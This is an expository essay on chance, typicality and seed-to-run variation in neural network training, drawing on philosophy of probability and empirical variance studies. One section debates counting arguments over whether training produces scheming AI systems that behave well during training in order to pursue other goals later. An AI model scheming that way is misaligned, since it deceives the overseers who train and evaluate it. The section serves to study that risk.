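According to Lewis, if the whole process is deterministic, including the choice of seed, each outcome always had a chance of 0 or 1, so it could not also have had an intermediate chance such as 50%.

### Can a deterministic run have a 30% chance?

Schaffer supports this denial with three arguments, which *Deterministic Chance* (Glynn, 2010) sets out and then rejects. The strongest uses Lewis's own principle. Lewis counts the laws of nature and the history of the world up to the present as admissible evidence. In a deterministic world, they entail whether the outcome will occur, so anyone who took them fully into account would be certain whether it will. If chance should guide that person's belief, it must be 0 or 1. For a training run, the code and the seed correspond to the laws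 and the history.

Schaffer's second argument is that an outcome with some chance of occurring should be possible under the same laws and the same history. A run from seed 42 that ends at −1 could not have ended at +1 without different code or a different seed. His third argument is that chances should follow from the laws and the history, and deterministic laws yield only chances of zero or one.

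Glynn replies that not all laws are laws of fundamental physics. In Mendel's genetics, if two pea plants each carry both versions of the genes for pea shape and pea colour, a plant bred from them has a 25% chance of carrying two matching copies of each gene. This law could hold even if every molecule obeyed deterministic rules. It also provides information that physics alone does not in usable form, because a huge variety of molecular arrangements can make up the same genetic type. Glynn therefore argues that the best summary of the world, in Lewis's sense, would include laws like Mendel's.

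Glynn holds that chances are relative to a level of description. The plant's chance can be 25% at the level of genes and 0 or 100% at the level of molecules, without contradiction. Similarly, a training run could have a 30% chance at the level of its recipe and a chance of 0 or 100% at the level of its exact starting weights. A defender of this view can treat the exact weights as inadmissible evidence about the recipe-level chance, like the testimony of the witness to the coin toss. Schaffer answers that such probabilities are only epistemic, meaning they describe what someone knows, and that Lewis's theory gives no reason to count rules like Mendel's as genuine laws.

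Emery criticizes the argument from possibility in *Compatibilism about Chance and Determinism*. Emery argues that its central premise depends either on a contentious view of time or on reasons that would eliminate chance even from an indeterministic world. Because science uses chances so much, eliminating them would be a serious loss.

Myrvold thinks that the choice between belief and chance leaves something out. His definition of an epistemic chance starts with all the degrees of belief about the starting state that a reasonable person could hold, given the information that people can get. The dynamics turn each of these into a probability for the outcome A at a later time t. If all the results lie within a small tolerance ε of the same number λ, then λ is the epistemic chance of A:

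|P_t(A) − λ| < ε for every reasonable starting distribution P₀

Here P_t is the distribution that the dynamics produce from P₀ after time t. With a learning rate of 2, the two-valley network has a 50% epistemic chance of ending up with a positive weight after 1,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, forecasters who don't know the starting range may reasonably say 30% or 50%, so the outcome has no epistemic chance. But if they know from the code that the program draws the starting weight uniformly from −0.7 to 0.3, and they don't know the seed, 30% is the only reasonable answer. A written initialization rule can therefore give an outcome an epistemic chance even when the dynamics don't mix.

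The best argument for this position is that it explains why people with different information agree on the odds and can test them by experiment, without falsely assuming that they know nothing or that the process is random. Robertson and Franklin prefer to call the resulting probabilities "objectified credences", because the inputs are credences, or degrees of belief. They also object that Myrvold explains why we should expect milk to mix with coffee, but not why it does.

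### Does the forecaster's number change?

For the run from seed 42, all these views lead to the same forecast of 30%. If Lewis and Schaffer are right, the chance is 1 for 30% of seeds and 0 for the rest. A forecaster with no idea which group 42 belongs to should be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 30% confident. If Glynn is right, the recipe-level chance is 30%, and the forecaster can use it directly. On Myrvold's view, once everyone can see the seed, reasonable people would put all their probability on a single starting point, so the epistemic chance is 0 or 1, though they may be unable to calculate which. Myrvold's version of the Principal Principle for unknown epistemic chances then gives 30% by the same sum.

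This reasoning treats seed 42 as a random draw from all the seeds, which is sensible only if nobody chose it for its results. It also departs from the strict theory of rational betting, in which a perfectly consistent person knows every consequence of the code and the seed, and so would never say 30%. Real forecasters, like someone betting on a distant digit of π, don't have time to compute the answer. The best they can do is rely on how often each answer occurs in similar cases.

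The dispute is therefore mostly about what to call the share of seeds that lead to an outcome. If a new recipe reduces that share from 30% to 3%, Schaffer can agree that the engineers changed something real but still deny that the share is a chance.

Uncertainty about the share of a recipe's seeds that produce some behaviour can change forecasts for several runs even when it doesn't change the forecast for one. Suppose one forecaster knows the share is 30%, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 0% or 60%. Both should give the next run a 30% chance of showing the behaviour. For two runs with independently chosen seeds, the first forecaster should give a 9% chance that both show it, and the second should give half of 36%, or 18%. If the first run shows the behaviour, the first forecaster should stay at 30% for the next one, and the second should go up to 60%.

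## Typicality arguments and what they can establish

A forecaster who says 30% has to defend the starting distribution behind that number. Predictions that hold for nearly all starting points need less support, because they usually survive moderate changes to the distribution. Philosophers of physics call such predictions typicality claims. Volchan (2006), in *Probability as typicality*, counts a property as typical if its exceptions are small enough:

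μ(exceptions) ≤ ε

Here μ is a probability measure, and ε is a tolerance much smaller than 1.

Suppose two forecasters use different measures over starting points, and the ratio of the second measure's weights to the first's varies by up to a factor of ten from one starting point to another. An outcome that covers 30% of starting points on the first measure could cover anything from 4% to 81% on the second. But exceptions that cover one part in a trillion on the first could cover at most one in a hundred billion on the second, so both forecasters can ignore them.

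### Nearly all sequences of coin tosses

Volchan illustrates typicality with 200 tosses of a fair coin. Each of the 2²⁰⁰ possible sequences has the same probability, but the overwhelming majority have between 50 and 150 heads. The exceptions, about 3 × 10⁻¹³ of the total, include the sequence of 200 heads. That sequence is as probable as any other, and it is atypical only because so few sequences are as lopsided.

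The typical range for the share of heads narrows as the number of tosses grows, which is the law of large numbers. The share is within two percentage points of 50% in just under half of all sequences of 200 tosses, and in 99.99% of sequences of 10,000.

*From the universe to subsystems* (Oldofredi, Lazarovici and colleagues, 2016) applies the law of large numbers to a world that obeys classical mechanics, where the initial state of the universe fixes the result of every coin toss. Some initial states would produce a world where two tosses out of three land tails, but these states are extremely rare on the usual measure. The probability of 1/2 describes how often coins land heads in a typical world, while the measure over initial states only defines "typical". Oldofredi and colleagues therefore think that only values close to 0 or 1 are meaningful for such a measure. *On the foundations of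 statistical mechanics* (2024) likewise treats a value of 1/3 as meaningless if the measure serves only to define "most".

Wilhelm argues in *Typicality First* that when scientists apply the law of large numbers to physical systems, they should take it to mean that frequencies are typically close to probabilities, where "typically" refers to the size of a set of possibilities. People often read the law as saying that frequencies will probably be close to probabilities, but that reading uses one probability to explain another.

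If 30% of a recipe's seeds lead to some skill, then 99.95% of all lists of 1,000 seeds contain between 250 and 350 that do. A forecaster can confidently expect a frequency in that range. But neither outcome is typical for the next run alone, because 30% and 70% are both far from 0 and 1. To justify 30% confidence that the next run will produce the skill, the forecaster needs a further principle, such as Lewis's principle that known chances should guide belief.

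Typicality claims are also robust only within limits. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, a million tosses typically give about 510,000 heads. That is 20 standard deviations from the 500,000 that a fair coin typically gives, so the two coins have almost no typical sequences in common. The bias changes the probability of each outcome only slightly, but over a million tosses these changes multiply into an enormous change in the probability of the whole sequence. A 1% change in the scale of a large network's starting weights matters so much for the same reason.

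### Why a gas spreads out

Ludwig Boltzmann used typicality arguments in the nineteenth century to explain how gases behave. Suppose a box contains 10²² molecules, and each is equally likely to be in either half. Fewer than one arrangement in 10^(8 billion) has at least 50.0001% of the molecules on the left. According to *Foundations of statistical mechanics and the status of the Born rule* (2019), Goldstein argued in 2001 that such differences in phase-space volume are enough to explain why a gas reaches equilibrium. Maudlin holds more generally that people ought to expect what is typical.

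But volume alone cannot make a gas spread. If the molecules were frozen on the left side of the box, they would stay there, even though evenly spread arrangements would still fill almost all of the space of possibilities. Frigg (2009), in *Typicality and the approach to equilibrium in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics*, separates three versions of the typicality explanation and rejects two of them because they leave out the dynamics. Jos Uffink makes a similar objection.

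In *Demystifying typicality*, Frigg and Werndl (2012) try to explain why typical starting points reach equilibrium and stay there. They argue that this happens because most gases have laws of motion that are epsilon-ergodic, meaning ergodic except on a very small set of states. "Most" here applies to the laws of motion, and it relies on a topological notion of closeness between them instead of a volume.

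Lazarovici and Reichert (2014), in *Typicality, Irreversibility and the Status of Macroscopic Laws*, reply that typicality was never meant as an alternative to Boltzmann's dynamical reasoning. They see the general argument as continuous with his H-theorem, which describes how collisions drive a gas towards equilibrium. The objection is strongest against inferring that a system will enter a region merely because the region is large. It is much weaker against the claim that nearly all starting points lead to equilibrium, because establishing that claim requires working out where the motion takes those points.

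The choice of measure is harder to defend. In *The Typical Principle* (2025), Wilhelm constructs a measure that gives size 1 to every set containing one particular world, in which electrons have positive charge, and size 0 to every other set. On that measure, electrons typically have positive charge. Wilhelm responds by allowing only physically possible worlds and the measures that physical laws invoke. Oldofredi and colleagues prefer measures that the dynamics leave unchanged, but concede that a gas has many such measures and that they must also appeal to simplicity. Training code removes most of this difficulty by specifying the distribution.

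Wilhelm's principle is that people should believe a claim if it is typically true given all their evidence and that evidence supports its being typical. Because all the evidence counts, a scientist who knows that a colleague has carefully prepared a gas that won't spread out should not expect it to, even though gases typically do. Similarly, a developer who chose a seed because of its unusual results can't rely on what most seeds do.

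Believing each typical claim separately can still lead to an absurd conclusion. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket typically loses, but they can't all lose. Wilhelm attributes the problem to the rule that anyone who should believe each of two claims should also believe both together, and he would give up that rule rather than the principle that we should believe typical claims.

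### Guarantees over random initialization

Many theorems about neural networks hold "with high probability over initialization". In a common form, if a network is wide enough, gradient descent brings the training loss below some target with probability at least 1 − δ over the random starting weights. This is a typicality claim with δ as the tolerance. The choice of probability measure needs no further defence if the code draws its starting weights from the distribution assumed in the theorem.

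A typical property may be of little use to a forecaster. For instance, the norm of the initial weight vector barely varies between seeds, so it does not help explain why two runs end differently.

δ is an upper bound on the probability of failure, not the probability itself. A theorem with δ = 1% allows anywhere from zero to about 43 million bad seeds among the 4.3 billion possible 32-bit seeds, and it usually gives no way to recognise them. If the proof requires an extremely wide network or very small steps, the theorem may not apply to the runs engineers carry out in practice.

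Theorists also have to distinguish "for every question, nearly every seed leads to a correct answer" from "nearly every seed leads to correct answers to every question". Suppose that for each of 1,000 questions, 99.9% of seeds lead to a network that answers correctly. If the errors are independent across questions, about 37% of seeds lead to a network that answers all the questions correctly. But every network might instead fail on exactly one question, as in Wilhelm's lottery. In that case no seed leads to a network that answers them all correctly, although a correct answer to each question is typical.

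A guarantee about starting weights does not automatically apply to trained ones. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that can replace sampling, with good guarantees for networks at initialization. The method would not work well throughout training, because training selects weights that lower the loss, so they are no longer purely random. The researchers suggest treating trained weights as a structured part that training has selected plus a random remainder, but leave this to future work.

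### The volume of weight space

Some researchers apply typicality to finished networks instead of starting points. Many settings of the weights fit the same training data. If networks with a certain behaviour took up most of the volume of those settings, one might expect training to produce that behaviour. As with the gas, this inference also depends on the dynamics, since gradient descent doesn't sample uniformly from all the settings that fit.

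Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler*, tested how close stochastic gradient descent (SGD) comes to Bayesian sampling. SGD is gradient descent on random batches of the training data. They used tasks with two possible labels and counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on a fixed set of test inputs. For each set-up they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starting weights, stopped each one as soon as it fitted all the training data, and counted how often each function appeared. This gave a direct estimate of the outcome distribution.

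They compared these counts with the probability of getting the same function by drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that fit the training data:

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

Here f is a function that fits the training set S, P(f) is the probability that random weights produce it, and P(S) is the probability that random weights fit S at all. Drawing enough random weights to measure these probabilities would have taken far too long, so the estimates come from an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. The probabilities of different functions varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and simple, accurate functions were by far the most probable. How often training produced a function correlated strongly with its probability, although the optimizer and batch size made some difference.

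Later tests gave conflicting results on the volume hypothesis, the idea that volume explains why networks do well on new data. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noted that Peleg and Hein's negative result came from at most 32 training examples, while a favourable one by Yang and colleagues came from much larger datasets. Pakman and colleagues studied dataset sizes in between, using image classifiers with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Their algorithm takes a random walk through the possible networks and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. It calculates how many networks have each combination from the amount of steering needed.

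Among networks of the basic design that fitted all 30 handwritten training digits, the most common test accuracy was 28.5%, while gradient descent averaged 58.7%. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap generally narrowed with more training data across three designs and two datasets, though for a deeper network it widened from 8.3 to 12.6 percentage points between 300 and 600 digits.

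The number of fitting networks fell very quickly on either side of the most common accuracy. A random network that fits the 600 digits will therefore almost certainly score about 75%, whereas a score of about 85% would be ordinary for a trained network. Training reliably finds networks that are atypical by volume, so a forecaster who knew only the volumes would have confidently predicted about 75% for a trained network, which is too low.

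*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize* (2025) also proves that the hypothesis fails for a simplified class of networks if they are wide enough relative to their depth. Mingard and colleagues' result still holds for the set-ups they tested, but volume is at best a rough guide to which solution training will reach.

### The odds of drawing a trained network at random

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance that random starting weights would fall in a region around the trained weights of Pythia 31M, a small language model, where predictions stay almost the same as the trained model's. The estimate is about one in 10^360,000,000, which averages to a factor of about 10^12 per weight.

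Researchers measure such a region by starting at the trained weights, picking a random direction, and searching for the distance r at which the predictions have changed by a set amount. In a space with n dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions. With a million weights, a direction in which the region extends 1% further than usual contributes about 10^4,321 times as much to that average as an ordinary one. A random sample will almost certainly miss the directions that contribute most, so the estimate will be far too small.

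Scherlis and Belrose improved the estimator by using information from the Adam optimizer to sample more often in flat directions, then correcting for the uneven sampling. The corrected estimator is right on average and very unlikely to be much too high, so they treat a larger estimate as a better one. They still don't know how close their estimates are to the true value.

They also compared a normal image classifier with a "poisoned" one, trained to fit the training data but do badly on other images. The poisoned network ended with a smaller volume, which fits the volume hypothesis, but it had the larger volume for much of training. Its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) adds that many small regions can have more total volume than a few large ones, so the size of individual regions doesn't determine which kind of network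 has more volume overall.

Pythia 31M is nevertheless an unsurprising result of training. Its exact behaviour is improbable in the same way as any particular sequence of 200 coin tosses, and a different seed would presumably have led to another language model that was just as unlikely to be drawn at random. Gradient descent also moves weights from almost anywhere in the initial distribution into regions that have almost no probability under that distribution. The forecaster needs to know the volume of starting points that lead to a behaviour, which can be large even if the trained networks occupy almost none of the weight space.

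### Counting arguments about scheming

The same confusion between spaces affects a dispute about whether training will produce schemers, which are AI systems that behave well during training so that they can pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* discusses a counting argument that it will. The argument is that a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to get high reward, while a schemer could have almost any goal, since behaving well for now would serve nearly all of them. There are "more" schemers in this sense, so, other things equal, training should produce one.

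Belrose and Pope (2024) answer with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A function that fits the examples can give any answers for the remaining pairs, and nearly all such functions get about one in 20,000 of those pairs right. By the counting argument, training should produce one of those useless functions, but real networks learn to add.

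The parody refutes an argument that gives every function the same weight. In a comment on the essay, Evan Hubinger defended a different count, which gives simple specifications more weight because they leave more of the network free to vary. If random bits determine a network's behaviour, a behaviour that takes 60 bits to specify has 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as many settings as one that takes 100. The rule for addition needs far fewer bits than a list of millions of arbitrary answers, so this count correctly favours networks that learn to add.

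The revised count's implications for scheming are less clear. Another commenter argued that it still favours schemers, because "pursue whatever goal happens to be here" is a short specification, and random bits can fill in the goal. A measure that penalised computation as well as length would instead favour honesty, since a deceptive system has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. The commenter granted this point but thought it might matter very little. Anyone worried about powerful AI already assumes that the system can plan and deceive, so the rarity of those abilities among random networks is irrelevant.

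Another commenter cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a game-playing program on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end. The program learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this. A vast number of other strategies would also have fitted the altered levels, so counting them was a poor guide to which one the program would learn. But the program was too simple to scheme, so the experiment cannot show how a system capable of deception would respond to similar training.

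A blog post from May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety*, compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer depends on what "random" means. It is 1/3 if we pick two random points on the circumference and join them, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint.

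In the discussion below the post, a critic replied that friendly goals would be rare in almost any reasonable space, so the choice of space hardly matters. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and pointed out that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Evolution produced legs anyway, because it did not draw sequences at random. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, but that this evidence gets weaker the more the space differs from how developers actually train AI systems.

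Belrose and Pope show that a large number of possible schemers doesn't make scheming likely, but this alone can't justify their estimate that the probability of scheming is 0.1% or less. They support that estimate with claims about which functions networks learn most easily, such as a bias towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do. Those claims need testing on systems that are capable of scheming.

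For a fixed training recipe, both sides could agree to count the starting points that lead to a scheming network, weighted by the distribution the code draws them from. Nobody has measured that share. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the volume of starting points around a given initialization that lead to the same final behaviour, which would come much closer to measuring the share than counting possible goals does.

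### Exceptions that matter

Even a correct typicality claim can be a bad basis for a decision. Volchan quotes Goldstein's view that we can use typicality only to judge when a set of exceptions is small enough to ignore. But how small the set must be depends on how much harm the exceptions would do.

Suppose one seed in 10,000 produces a system that causes $10 billion of damage. Good behaviour is typical by most standards, and a developer could reasonably believe that the next run will turn out well. The expected damage is still $1 million per run, so a $100,000 test that catches half of the dangerous systems would be well worth buying. If developers carry out 1,000 such runs from independently chosen seeds, the chance that at least one produces a dangerous system is 9.5%.

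## How much of the variation in accuracy and loss is explained

Estimating how many seeds lead to a rare failure takes a great many runs. Accuracy and loss are easier to study, because every run produces a value for them and researchers have repeated some recipes thousands of times. The test score of a single run is a sum:

score = recipe's average + run's true difference from that average + luck with the test questions

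A claim to have explained the variation in scores can therefore mean several things. It may mean that most of the variation is luck, which would disappear on a large enough test. It may mean that the true differences between runs come from a particular source, such as the initial weights or the order of the data. In a comparison of recipes, it may mean that the recipes, rather than chance, account for most of the differences.

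### Lucky seeds

In 2023, Jordan trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, the networks classified 94.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. The luckiest and unluckiest runs were 1.4 points apart, and a few seeds gave accuracies above 95%. A developer might easily conclude that those seeds had produced better networks.

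Jordan split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Choosing a seed by its test score would barely have improved results on new images.

This is because each network's errors on different test images were nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these successes were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of networks would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Of the nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed from independence by more than two percentage points.

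With independent errors, a test score is like the average of 10,000 tosses of coins with different biases. If εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong, and n is the number of images, the variance of the score is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, very close to the measured 0.149. Subtracting the predicted variance from the measured variance gives an estimate of the distribution-wise variance, which is the variance in accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. Jordan estimates its square root at 0.033 points, so only about a twentieth of the observed variance came from real differences in quality between runs.

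That fraction depends on the size of the test set. Testing the same networks on 200,000 images would shrink the noise from 0.145 to about 0.032 points, and half of the observed variance would then be real. The true spread of 0.033 points is therefore more useful to a forecaster than the fraction.

After four epochs of training, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, and independent errors could account for only 0.22 points. The true spread was 0.52 points, about sixteen times as large as after 64 epochs.

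### Predicting the noise from the error rate

Jordan also derived a formula that predicts the noise without repeated runs. It relies on a property called class-wise calibration, which Jiang and colleagues discovered in 2021. This property means that among the images that 30% of a recipe's runs label "cat", about 30% are cats.

Suppose there are two classes, positive and negative, and a share q of runs label an image positive. By calibration, such images are positive with probability q. A run wrongly labels one positive with probability q(1 − q) and wrongly labels one negative with the same probability, so the error rate on these images is 2q(1 − q).

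For any one of these images, whichever its true class, whether a run gets it right is a coin toss with variance q(1 − q). This is half the error rate. Averaging over n images with independent errors divides the variance by n, so

variance of the test score ≈ error rate / (2n)

With 10,000 images and an error rate of 6%, the variance is 0.06/20,000 = 0.000003, and the standard deviation is about 0.17 percentage points. Two runs of the same recipe would then have more than a one in five chance of differing by over 0.3 points, even if they were equally good.

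The usual binomial formula for the variance, error × (1 − error)/n, gives a larger standard deviation, 0.24 points. It treats every image as equally hard, but test sets contain many images that every run gets right, and these add no variation. Jordan checked the new formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by splitting CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups in different ways. It closely matched the measured spreads (R² = 0.996). With k classes, calibration guarantees only that the variance is at least error/(nk). For the original ten-class task, the resulting lower bound on the standard deviation is 0.075 points, half the measured value.

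The derivation also shows that two runs give different answers with probability 2q(1 − q), which equals the error rate. At 6% error, two runs disagree on about 600 of 10,000 images, even though their total scores usually differ by no more than a few dozen images.

### Where runs really differ

Jordan found much larger true differences when fine-tuning BERT-large, the bigger of two versions of the language model BERT, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Jordan fine-tuned each version 1,000 times.

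| Training | Standard deviation of test accuracy | Estimated true spread | Share of variance that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 points | 0.52 points | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 | 5% |
| ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 | 8% |
| BERT-base fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-large fine-tuning | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

The accuracy of BERT-large varied by more than 15 points between runs, so developers who fine-tune it several times and keep the best version get a better model. With BERT-base, the same procedure mostly picks a version that scored well on the validation questions by chance.

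Real differences between networks also appeared on unfamiliar test data. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet. The true spread in their accuracy was 0.034 points on photographs like those in the training data, but 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch (a collection of drawings) and about 0.18 points on two other unfamiliar collections. Networks that did well on one unfamiliar collection were generally no better on the others. The main exception was a modest correlation between accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and accuracy on another collection that contains many drawings.

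Jordan did not find out why this happens, but cites a theory from Cohen-Wang and colleagues. In a simple logistic regression model, they showed that predictions for inputs outside the range of the training data depend more on the starting weights. This fits the intuition that training constrains a network less where it has no examples. A small spread between runs on a standard test is therefore weak evidence of a small spread in use, where inputs may be less like the training data.

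Even on familiar data, the spread in test accuracy may not show how much the true spread has changed. When Jordan doubled the learning rate of the CIFAR-10 recipe from its best value, the standard deviation of test accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated distribution-wise variance, which measures the true spread, rose fivefold.

### Initialization or data order?

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether initial weights or data order matters more. *Training variance and performance evaluation of neural networks in speech* (2016) reports that 50 speech networks with different initial weights but the same data order ended with very similar losses, and that changing the data order as well spread the losses much more widely. Among later studies that Jordan lists, Bouthillier and colleagues also found a larger effect from data order, but Bhojanapalli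 and colleagues found that fixing the initial weights made networks' predictions more similar and fixing the data order did not.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the networks, the length of training and the learning rate. *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks* (2021) studied very small networks. In networks with one hidden unit, different initial weights sometimes led to solutions with opposite signs, but this never happened when the initial weights were the same, however thoroughly the researchers shuffled the data. The two-valley network behaves similarly at a low learning rate. Fort and colleagues found that data order mattered less than initial weights when the learning rate was lower than ideal.

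How much each source matters also depends on the outcome measured. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that neither source affected accuracy on familiar data, but both affected accuracy on unfamiliar data about equally.

There may also be no good answer to what share of the variance each source of randomness causes, because sources can interact. Suppose two independent sources, A and B, are each equally likely to be +1 or −1. If a run's score is A + B, its variance is 2, and fixing either source reduces it to 1, so each source is responsible for half. If the score is A × B, the variance is 1, and it stays at 1 when A is fixed, because B can still change the sign. The same is true when B is fixed. Either source alone can produce all the variance, so the shares add up to 200%.

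In the second case, analysis of variance, the standard statistical method for dividing up variation, would attribute all the variance to the interaction between A and B and none to either source alone. This is because no value of either source leads to better scores on average over the other. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) applied this method to BERT, so its results are not directly comparable with those of experiments that vary one source and measure the spread.

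After long training, one source of randomness can produce almost as much variation as several combined. Jordan separated three sources: initial weights, data order and the random distortions applied to images. After one epoch, varying any one of them produced 60 to 75% of the variance from varying all three, so the shares already added up to about 200%. After 64 epochs, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 for all three sources together. This would be expected if slightly changing a single weight is enough to cause nearly the full variation. A developer who fixes the initial weights but not the data order should therefore expect almost no improvement in reproducibility.

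### Fifty pretraining runs

Most of these experiments used small image classifiers, because pretraining a language model many times is expensive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released repeated training runs of Pythia, a family of open language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. The seeds changed both the initial weights and the composition of the batches.

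At each size, average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across nearly all seeds. To compare individual answers, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 training steps, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If a test has four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time.

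Two of the fifty runs, both of the largest size, were outliers in which the loss suddenly jumped during training. An average and a standard deviation do not describe such a mixture of ordinary and damaged runs well. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), researchers deliberately added noise to the training data, and two of four runs that differed only in their seeds diverged. With clean data, none of 20 seeds diverged at any of the model sizes studied.

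The PolyPythias release also includes 160-million-weight models meant to separate the effects of initial weights and data order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used such models to study which kinds of text influenced training at each stage. It suggested that data order might matter somewhat more than initial weights.

Two months later, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reported that the model files supposedly differing only in initial weights came from runs with the same initial weights and the same data order. These were slightly perturbed repeats of one run, so comparing them cannot show the effect of new initial weights. The mistake did accidentally repeat, in a language model, the experiment of changing almost nothing, and by the end of training the models' weights were about as far from the original model's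 as those of models with a different data order.

### When seeds agree on the next word

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five PolyPythias seeds at each size gave to every possible next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s)/q(s)]

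where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two models give to token s. It is zero if the models agree exactly. If one gives two tokens 90% and 10% and the other gives them 50% each, it is about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

Training had four phases:

- Until about step 16, all the models gave nearly equal probability to every token, and the differences between seeds hardly changed.
- From step 16 to 256, the models learned how common each token is, and their predictions quickly became more alike.
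- From step 256 to 2,000, they began to use context, and their predictions moved sharply apart.
- After step 2,000, their predictions slowly became more alike again, faster in larger models. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

The loss fell throughout, including the third phase. The models were all getting better at predicting text, but in different ways.

At the end of training, models from different seeds made similar predictions for common tokens and for function words such as "the", but agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Their predictions for rare tokens differed more than they had before training. A low average loss can hide these differences because common tokens make up much of ordinary text.

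Larger models reconverge faster, which is encouraging for forecasts, but 410 million weights is small by current standards. The five seeds also include one of the two outlier runs at that size, which affects four of the ten pairs. The normal runs may therefore agree more closely with each other than the reported average.

### Loss and test scores in larger models

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens each. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. At the end of training, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.12 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with about 10,000 questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, it was 1.75 points, and the average score was 11.9%.

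The spread between seeds is more fairly compared with one standard error of a single model's score than with the score's 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either side. On three of Madaan and colleagues' 14 tests, the spread was clearly larger than one standard error, though they point out that it was generally well below the 95% confidence interval.

Independent errors cannot produce this result, because the spread they produce is at most one binomial standard error, and reaches that only if every question is equally hard. On Big Bench (Hard), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the seed spread was 0.87 points and the standard error about 0.55, so the true spread was probably at least 0.7 points. But these figures are averages over 21 stages of training, and the finished models may have differed less.

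Real differences between runs are easier to see in the loss. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 in validation loss over five seeds of a model with 50 million weights. The estimated noise from the finite validation set was only 0.00063, so about 95% of the variance came from real differences between runs, almost exactly the reverse of Jordan's result for accuracy. The two results are compatible because the validation set was large (204,800 text sequences) and loss reflects small changes in probability that may not change any answer from right to wrong.

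The correction for noise may even have been too large, because it includes variation from whether the sampled sequences happened to be easy or hard. That variation raises or lowers the scores of all five models together, so it does not add to the spread between them.

In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (October 2026) repeated training runs at a larger scale. They trained two models, one with 8 billion weights and one with about 30 billion, three times each on a trillion tokens per run. The final losses differed by at most 0.03 to 0.06% between repeats, but test scores varied much more. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning, the best and worst repeats of each model were nearly three points apart. More than three runs per model would probably show a wider range.

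Fine-tuning can also add more variation than the choice of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied only the seed for the small set of added weights and the data order, and found that the variance from training was roughly twice the variance from sampling test questions. Confidence intervals based on a single model leave out the variance from training.

### Telling recipes apart

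Whether run-to-run variation matters to a developer comparing two recipes depends on how much the recipes differ. If their true average scores are one run-to-run standard deviation apart and the scores follow bell curves, a developer who trains each recipe once will rank them correctly about 76% of the time. With a gap of two standard deviations, this rises to 92%.

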